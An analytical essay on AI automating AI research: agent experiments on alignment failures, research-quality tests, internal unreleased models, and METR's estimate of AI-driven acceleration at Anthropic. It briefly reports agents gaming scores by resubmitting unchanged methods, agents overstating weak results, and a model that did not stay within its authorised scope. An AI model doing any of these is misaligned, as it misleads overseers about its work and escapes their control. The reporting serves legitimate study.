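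The most ambitious of these scored experiments had AI carry out a whole cycle of research, from reading the literature to proposing and testing new methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten ways a model can behave against its developers' wishes, such as flattering users, lying under pressure and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each of these alignment failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see each other's results and build on each other's code.

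The score for each failure combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closed. They combined these fractions using a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

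On all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. So the agents had found real improvements, at least for small models, and not just ways to raise the scores. A few agents did try to cheat. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

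For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea instead of letting them choose their own direction didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 that received a score. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. The scoring rule especially disadvantaged people who couldn't try again, because an idea that helped on two benchmarks but did nothing on a third scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human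 idea scored above zero without reducing the model's general ability. The agents would probably have had many zeros too if each had submitted only its first idea.

The experiment is better evidence that agents can make trial and error very productive when each attempt is short and needs little computing power. Training 150 small models for half an hour each takes 75 hours on a single chip. Agents can't search this way when one attempt takes months and much of a company's computing power.

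### When a researcher judges the result

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that no program could score. They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't yet public, so agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and more for experiments. The original researchers, who had worked on the same questions for months, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

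The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they gave up those ideas after testing them on small datasets, some synthetic, and presented the weak negative results as important findings. So the agents had promising ideas but couldn't tell what a proper test would require.

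Kirgis and colleagues also told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and these reviews identified many of the problems that the team later raised. Across dozens of rounds, none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the research. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in different software, made nearly all the same mistakes when it attempted one of the questions.

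Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, so the experiment compares the agents with a publication standard and can't show whether people would have done better in that time. But a super-engineer would have to meet that standard or a higher one, and these agents were far below it.

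In these experiments, agents did well when a program scored their work but poorly when success depended on judgement. An agent can see from its score when an idea has failed, which gives it a reason to try another. On an open-ended question, it has to decide for itself what evidence would be convincing and when to start again. Open-ended questions also tend to take longer, so length may explain some of the difference, since an agent that can work well for two days may not be able to for six.

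The pattern has exceptions. In Owen and Bye's test, models fell far short of the human technique even though success was easy to measure. A score may not help much if raising it requires inventing something new. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in real work inside the company, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching runs, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Programs can test code, so a simple version of the pattern would imply a higher success rate for writing it.

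Results are also harder to trust when the work is judged rather than scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks that are hard to check, automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Kirgis and colleagues had reviewers who already knew the subject unusually well. A company using thousands of agents to explore new questions wouldn't have such a reviewer for each question, so it could misjudge how fast its research was progressing.

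### Gains that appear only at large scale

Agents do best when experiments are small and quick, so it matters a lot whether small experiments can reveal the ideas that improve large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by running new experiments on some of the field's past algorithmic advances.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that, because of better algorithms, training a language model to a given level of performance in 2023 took about 1/22,000 of the computing power it took in 2012. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues reversed one improvement at a time in a small modern model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same quality.

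Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements gave less than a twofold gain each. Multiplying the separate gains gave a total of 21.7, but the improvements gave a gain of only 7.9 when tested together. This is direct evidence against predicting an enormous total by multiplying separate speed-ups. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

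Much of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help more as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest standard of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352. The discovery that models should be trained on more data for their size reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total reduction to a factor of about 3,360, of which the two large changes account for 88% on a logarithmic scale.

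The largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation to 2023 is very long, and a small error in the trend would change the estimate a lot. The direct comparison of transformers with LSTMs still seems more convincing than the historical analysis by Ho and colleagues, who looked for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. Computing power and algorithms improved together over the years they studied, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The comparison also strengthens the suspicion that existing estimates of r are too high for a fixed stock of chips.

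Suppose a super-engineer runs many thousands of automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips, and they screen new ideas on small models. A small test will reveal an idea's benefit if that benefit is the same at every scale. But an idea whose benefit grows with scale may look mediocre in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that it could even make a small model worse. The researchers could then discard an idea as important as the transformer along with thousands that really are useless. To avoid this, they would have to use scarce computing power on larger tests or learn to predict which ideas will improve with scale. Having many fast researchers would help with larger tests only if they chose the tests well, and predicting which ideas will improve with scale depends on judgement.

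A fixed stock of chips would also remove a source of progress that past researchers had. The transformer's advantage over older networks kept growing after its invention because training runs kept getting larger. A company whose training runs had stopped growing would benefit from a new method only once, at its current scale, and would then need another. Gundlach and colleagues found only two such large changes between 2017 and 2023.

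This makes a software-only explosion less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. Even with a fixed stock of chips, a leading company would have a very large number of them, so its super-engineer could still benefit greatly from any new method that works best in huge training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't experiment with training data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of progress in pre-training, or with the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the improvement since 2023. Gains from better data or reinforcement learning may or may not depend on scale.

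### More researchers on the same chips

None of these experiments measures how much faster AI research would go if a company had far more research labour but no more chips. An experiment could test this by giving groups of, say, 1, 10 and 100 automated researchers the same goal, with the same number of chips for each group, and recording how long each group took to reach a given score.

The range has to be wide because a doubling wouldn't reveal whether chips are a serious bottleneck. In the production function from the growth models, ignoring duplicated work, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research about 30 times faster if labour substitutes easily for computing power (σ = 2). It makes research 10 times faster in the middle case (σ = 1) and only about twice as fast if labour and computing power are strong complements (σ = 0.5).

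No one seems to have published such an experiment, though Chen and colleagues have built much of what it would need. Their agents cost about $4 an hour to run, so running a hundred of them for 48 hours would cost about $19,000. The agents would have to share a fixed number of chips for training. The chips that run the agents would count as labour, since otherwise larger groups would in effect get extra computing power for experiments.

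The results would be more useful if researchers then trained a much larger model with each group's best method, to check whether the methods found with extra labour still work at scale. They could also compare a hundred copies of an older model with a few copies of a better one, because a group of mediocre researchers might be limited by chips long before a group with good judgement would be.

An experiment with small models would leave doubt about whether its results apply to research on the largest ones, and only AI companies have enough chips to test whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. Those figures would help, but companies have usually added staff and chips at the same time, so it would be hard to tell from spending alone which was responsible for any progress.

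## What AI companies are building first and keeping inside

A company that saw an AI engineer as the fastest route to superintelligence would try to build one and might keep it secret. The leading AI companies say they want to automate AI research, and they have models that outsiders can't use. But a company that only wanted to sell a good product safely would do many of the same things, so this behavior is weak evidence that they are pursuing superintelligence this way.

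### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has been the most explicit about what it plans to build and in what order. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline.

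OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated AI researcher would advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, so that one improvement could lead to another. Neither definition requires skill at law, medicine or business, so OpenAI's plan puts AI research ahead of general superhuman ability. But the automated researcher could fall well short of a Superhuman AI Researcher, since OpenAI could meet its 2028 target with a system that still depends on people to choose the research questions.

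The intern needs a lot of help. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the unclear cases. Agents that need this much steering probably don't yet qualify as an Automated Coder.

Still, OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that people worked. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. Some teams set up office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments, but attendance has fallen this year and one team has stopped holding them.

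In OpenAI's research, agents work 3.1 hours for every hour people work, or about three-quarters of the total. As eWeek points out, this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Four agents trying the same fix in parallel for an hour count as four hours, so the ratio can make the research sound more automated than it is.

The agents' tasks are more informative. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, and agents did much more monitoring of training runs and technical troubleshooting. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This is partly because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and deciding to drop a project takes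 far fewer tokens than writing its code. But it is also consistent with OpenAI's account that people still judge which ideas to pursue.

The March 2028 date is a goal, and OpenAI may choose to miss it. In the same announcement, the company cautions that rapid recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors, isn't necessarily something to pursue. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown at the same time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar call that month, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it.

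### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic uses an R&D Automation Index to grade its AI research and development by how much of the work its model Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" under 1% of this work in February and 26% in August. People still supervise the work Claude leads, which is graded AL4.

A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is remarkable, but it should be read with care. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models did the grading, and a model might overrate work by another version of itself. The share can also grow without AI replacing anyone. Suppose people do 100 units of research, and Claude adds 35 units that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude then leads 35 of 135 units, or 26%, while people do as much as before. The extra work may be useful, but it is probably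 the work people considered least urgent.

Other evidence suggests that the most important research is mostly outside the 26%. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, and less through work it did entirely alone (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

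The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review of that code became the bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, that if Anthropic's trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the first quarter of the work was. If the remaining work includes most of the decisions about which research questions to pursue, the index could keep climbing quickly for a while and then stall well short of 100%.

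### A rating for self-improvement

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which includes a category for AI self-improvement. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the High level in this category. On 17 November, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published that day, rates Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High.

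In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, Critical, requires roughly the full automation of AI research. If those definitions still applied in November 2026, OpenAI was claiming to have a very good assistant, and a super-engineer would count as Critical.

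The tests behind the rating also measure engineering more than research taste. As thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relates, OpenAI used five:

- finding out why a real OpenAI research experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writing a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time it takes to train a small language model to a given accuracy
- improving an already trained model at a given task, with limited time and computing power
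- training a model for a machine-learning competition

In each of these five tests, someone else has chosen the problem and decided what counts as success. thezvi reports a huge jump on the third and doubts that the tests give a full picture, but thinks they are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model.

OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it is releasing that it considers High for self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether it already had others inside the company. Anyone can now pay to use GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In the secret super-engineer scenario, the company would keep such a model to itself. Either OpenAI isn't following that strategy, or GPT-6.2 Astra isn't yet good enough at research to be worth hiding.

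### General models and the market for code

OpenAI didn't market GPT-6.2 Astra as an AI engineer. Its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, starts with slides, spreadsheets and documents, then covers law, finance and science. On one set of legal assignments, the model passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On a test of scientific work, it scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September.

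These results look more like a general model improving at many things together than a model improving faster at engineering than at other skills. But OpenAI chose which results to publish, and a 9-point gain on one test can't be compared with a 5-point gain on another, so we can't tell from the announcement whether AI research or legal work improved more. The announcement is still some evidence against the idea that companies are building a separate AI engineer with little ability at anything else, because the system that OpenAI rates most highly for AI research is also its best spreadsheet assistant.

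Companies make specialised versions of their models. OpenAI has a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers and a model, GPT-6 Cyber, for security work. A version specialised in AI research would be just as feasible, and the public might never hear of it.

The outside market for AI coding is very large. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. This demand could explain rapid progress in coding, so that progress is poor evidence that companies are deliberately building an AI engineer first, though they may end up building one anyway.

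Training for skills that only an AI developer needs would be better evidence. Few customers want a model that can debug OpenAI's failed experiments or write fast code for OpenAI's own chips. OpenAI tests for both skills, but as part of a safety assessment, so the tests don't show that it trains models specifically for these tasks. OpenAI's stated goal of an automated AI researcher is still the clearest sign of what it intends.

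Using a model internally first can also be an ordinary stage of product development. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* reports that MiniMax gave an internal version of M2.7 to its reinforcement learning team. By MiniMax's account, the model handled 30% to 50% of the team's workflow, including reading papers, tracking experiments and fixing code, and people stepped in for critical decisions. In one experiment, it spent more than 100 rounds changing code, testing the result and keeping or discarding each change, which raised performance on MiniMax's internal tests by 30%. MiniMax then released the model. OpenAI similarly used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to find bugs in that model's own training before releasing it.

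### Unreleased models and the reasons for withholding them

METR found three recent models at Anthropic that the company hadn't released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July 2026, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. Anthropic's staff were already using its most capable internal model in their work.

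OpenAI has restricted some of its releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch began with a limited set of organisations and was to reach all paying ChatGPT customers over the following days. The company has been stricter with GPT-6 Cyber, which only selected security teams and other approved partners can use, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* The model helped researchers find 588 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

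The handling of GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Astra fits safety concerns better than a plan to hoard an AI engineer. Internal use is one way to tell these motives apart, because a company hoarding an AI engineer would use it as heavily as possible, while a company worried about a model would restrict its own staff's use too.

In August 2026, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required its researchers to run the model in more secure environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, reinforcement learning on Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing power than before. Other models used 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Together, these figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined total. OpenAI was therefore using its strongest model less, the reverse of what a super-engineer strategy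 would require, but the restriction reduced the total by only about 2%.

A company may also delay or limit a release because the model costs too much to run. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman called it a giant, expensive model and said OpenAI didn't have enough chips to offer it to all its subscribers at once. OpenAI withdrew the model from its service for developers that July. If a model is too expensive for most customers but saves a company's researchers enough time to be worth the expense, the company will use it internally and sell a smaller one. It could then end up with something close to the secret super-engineer without having planned to.

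Competition gives companies reasons both to withhold models and to release them. Rivals can train their own models on a released model's outputs (distillation), and a company that believes its model speeds up research may not want competitors to have it. But a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release, and customers can go elsewhere. Investors also generally like to see products. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

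Companies also delayed releases by several months before AI could automate research. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and refinement, and GPT-4 couldn't have run a research programme. So the existence of Models 2, 3 and 4 doesn't by itself show that Anthropic has changed its strategy. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic holding back a model it could profitably sell and using a growing share of its chips to run that model for research. METR saw figures for how much Anthropic spent on running agents over time, but they aren't public.

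### How secrecy changes the public view of takeoff

At the old pace of AI progress, a company that releases its models six months after finishing them is hiding half a year of progress. If AI help has made all progress ten times faster, the same delay hides five years of progress at the old pace, so the gap grows even if the company becomes no more secretive.

A constant six-month delay between building models and releasing them wouldn't make takeoff look abrupt, though, because the public would see the same acceleration six months later. A takeoff that was gradual inside the company would look sudden to the public only if the company stopped releasing its best models for a while and then closed the gap all at once.

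Suppose a company starts with a six-month delay. Its pace of progress then rises to 2 times the old pace for six months, 5 times for the next six and 10 times for the six after that. The table measures progress in years at the old pace, starting from the best public model on the first day.

| Months since the start | Inside the company | Public, with a steady six-month delay | Public, if the company releases nothing until month 18 |
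|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 18 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

In the last column, the public sees no progress for a year and a half, then nine years' worth in a day. Staff at the company see a fast acceleration with warning signs along the way. An outsider and an employee could therefore give completely different answers about how fast takeoff was, and both could be right about what they saw.

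Rivals limit how much one company can hide. thezvi notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If Anthropic stopped releasing models and OpenAI didn't, the public would still see OpenAI's progress, and Anthropic could hide only its lead over OpenAI. The nine-year jump requires one company to be far ahead or all the leaders to withhold their models together. A lead would grow quickly if the leader's research ran ten times faster than everyone else's.

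Someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump in ability, at Claude Mythos Preview, with little change in pace otherwise, thezvi points out. Once METR added the internal models, the faster pace looked sustained. Infobae reports that Anthropic's safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR's central estimate was 1.9 because METR included newer unreleased models. The difference is small given the large amount of secret data, and it is well within METR's margin of error.

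By the time METR published its findings in early November, Model 2 had been finished for at least three months. If Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old pace, as METR estimated, it made about six months of old-pace progress out of public view in those three months. The real gap between its internal and public models was probably different, since Anthropic had released other models in the meantime and nobody outside the company knows how they compare with Model 2.

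Even a released model may do more inside the company than outside it. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, suggests that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The number is a loose guess, but a customer using one coding assistant can't easily tell what thousands of copies could do together.

Outsiders mostly learn about internal progress from documents that the companies control. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

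METR's own account has a similar problem. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access, including about 15 staff interviews, and in return could remove anything from the public version. METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat published, arguing that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster too. The second reason is serious if automated research is dangerous, but it also means that outsiders will have the least evidence about an acceleration when its causes matter most.

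OpenAI has released figures on how well its models predict text after pre-training, including a model it hasn't yet launched, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The figures show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. They leave out everything OpenAI does after pre-training, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. But regular releases of such figures for both internal and released models would let outsiders notice a widening gap between the two without learning how the company produced it.

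## Measurements of how much AI has sped up AI development

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast that month as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. METR published the assessment on 5 November after eleven weeks of work at the company. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a program or a language model can grade the result. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

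A doubling is small next to the speed-ups in *AI 2027*, but large for a company that still relies on human researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, and much of AI progress comes from buying more computing power, so, as METR explains, a company would have to increase its other inputs enormously to speed up its overall progress by much. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased them toward that finding.

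### What METR could see

The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used for each kind of training, and years of data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. They could also see the company's headcount, which staff had contributed to which advances, and how much code each of several research teams had merged. thezvi reproduces the whole list. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

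METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met the team often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR could hardly have understood the numbers without them, but it also depended on them to tell it what data existed.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It admits the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

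thezvi takes METR to be implying that a stronger case lies behind the public one. That may be right, but METR also describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Seeing all of it might make a reader less certain of the doubling.

### The index and its results

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which can keep rising after models have mastered some of its benchmarks. To measure acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against its date, fits one line to the models before a chosen cutoff and another to later ones, and divides the second slope by the first.

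Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.7 shows how much the result can depend on a single model. A line through eight models up to Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend. That made progress look faster, but Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, was only one point above the line, within the margin of error. This sensitivity to one model is why the scores of unreleased models were so valuable to METR.

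METR's main estimate from the index is that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the new one would be about 26.

| Estimate | How many times faster than before |
|---|---|
| Index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, Anthropic's models, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
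| Index, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The 95% interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of calculating the speedup. The second row shows how much the answer changes when METR makes different reasonable choices, and its lower end is hardly any acceleration. The last row is a judgement based on the hidden evidence as well. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project accept it, but they disagreed among themselves.

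The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is the hardest to reconcile with METR's conclusion. Bot Mutiny relays METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. The true acceleration would then probably be closer to 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the other companies' scores misleading and the 1.9 more trustworthy.

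A modest error in the earlier scores could explain the gap. If Anthropic had really been improving by 18.5 points a year before October 2025, instead of 13.6, then 26 points a year would be an acceleration of 1.4. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that starts behind its rivals can also improve quickly for a while by adopting methods they already use, although this explanation gets weaker once the company has caught up.

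Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures of AI capability it tested. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People came up with that method, so faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls the figure substantially uncertain. It could confidently rule out one other explanation, growth in training compute. That growth has long been responsible for much of AI's progress, but it could explain a faster pace only if it had sped up, and the figures METR saw show that it hadn't.

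The remaining possible causes are better algorithms, better data, more staff, more computing power for experiments, and AI's help with all of these. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

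The progress multiplier is how many times faster progress is than it would have been without AI. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then other changes at the company would have raised the pace to 1.2 without AI. The progress multiplier is therefore 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

It also covers all progress, including progress from chips. Suppose again that algorithms and chips each accounted for half of progress at the old pace. If chips have kept contributing at the same rate, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast as before for the total to double. Without AI they would have improved 1.4 times as fast as before, so the multiplier for algorithms alone is 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1.

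Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve about 5 times faster. By this rough calculation, Anthropic had achieved a good part of that speedup using AI that people still direct. Human engineers working with AI assistants can therefore noticeably speed up AI development before any company has a superhuman AI engineer, which would make takeoff start more gradually than in a scenario that begins with one.

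### Why twelvefold productivity can mean twofold progress

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, people who used the company's most capable internal model in October reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In METR's controlled trial of early-2025 tools, programmers who had been slowed down believed that AI had sped them up. METR has since repeated that reports of very high speed-ups can be quite unreliable. A few extreme answers can also distort an average. If nine people say they are 4 times as productive and one says 84 times,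 the average is 12 times.

METR had similar complaints about a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence for this because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the coarse answers it offered. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

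In the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that it was unclear what Anthropic meant by the figure or how far the company believed it. The survey was almost the only direct evidence of acceleration available to the public, but almost no information about it had been published. METR's assessment improves on the survey by measuring how fast the models got better, as well as asking people how fast they felt they were working.

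The polls could be accurate and the overall rate still only double. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole gets done

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) = 2.0 times faster.

The production function from the growth models gives a similar answer. In its middle case (σ = 1), with salaries at a third of costs, 12 times as much labour multiplies research effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. Allowing for duplicated work reduces this to about 1.8. If algorithms account for half of progress, overall progress would be between 1.4 and 1.6 times faster, a little less than the 1.7 implied by METR's estimates.

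People also use AI assistants for work they wouldn't bother to do by hand. A researcher who used to make one chart of an experiment might now make twelve and look closely at two. The researcher may have learned only slightly more from the experiment, even if they would naturally describe themselves as twelve times as productive.

### From code to finished work

Anthropic has also published a less subjective figure. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

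METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) analyzed the eightfold increase and concluded that, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. In the σ = 1 case, if research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and only the amount of code changes, the increase multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Output more than doubles as long as code's weight is more than a third.

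Others at METR disagree with Kwa, whose argument depends heavily on the assumption about quality. AI can easily produce needlessly long code, or code for experiments that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If half of the extra code is like this, the calculation starts from a much smaller increase.

Outside the AI companies, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the effects of AI coding tools from writing code to releasing and using the software. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads didn't increase correspondingly. Each step needs something the coding tool doesn't supply, such as a decision about what to build, a review of the code, or people who want the program.

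On those figures, each doubling of coding activity leads to about 19% more releases. At that rate, Anthropic's eightfold increase, which is three doublings, would lead to about 70% more finished work. An AI company may do better, because its engineers work closely together and already have a use for whatever speeds up their research. But they also have to wait for chips to run experiments, which most programmers don't. The study doesn't directly estimate the effect on AI research, but it is a good reason not to read either the 8 or the 12 as a rate of progress.

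### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's public estimates have been lower than METR's. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. It was less confident of this than before, because its models had begun to reach the maximum scores on its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026).

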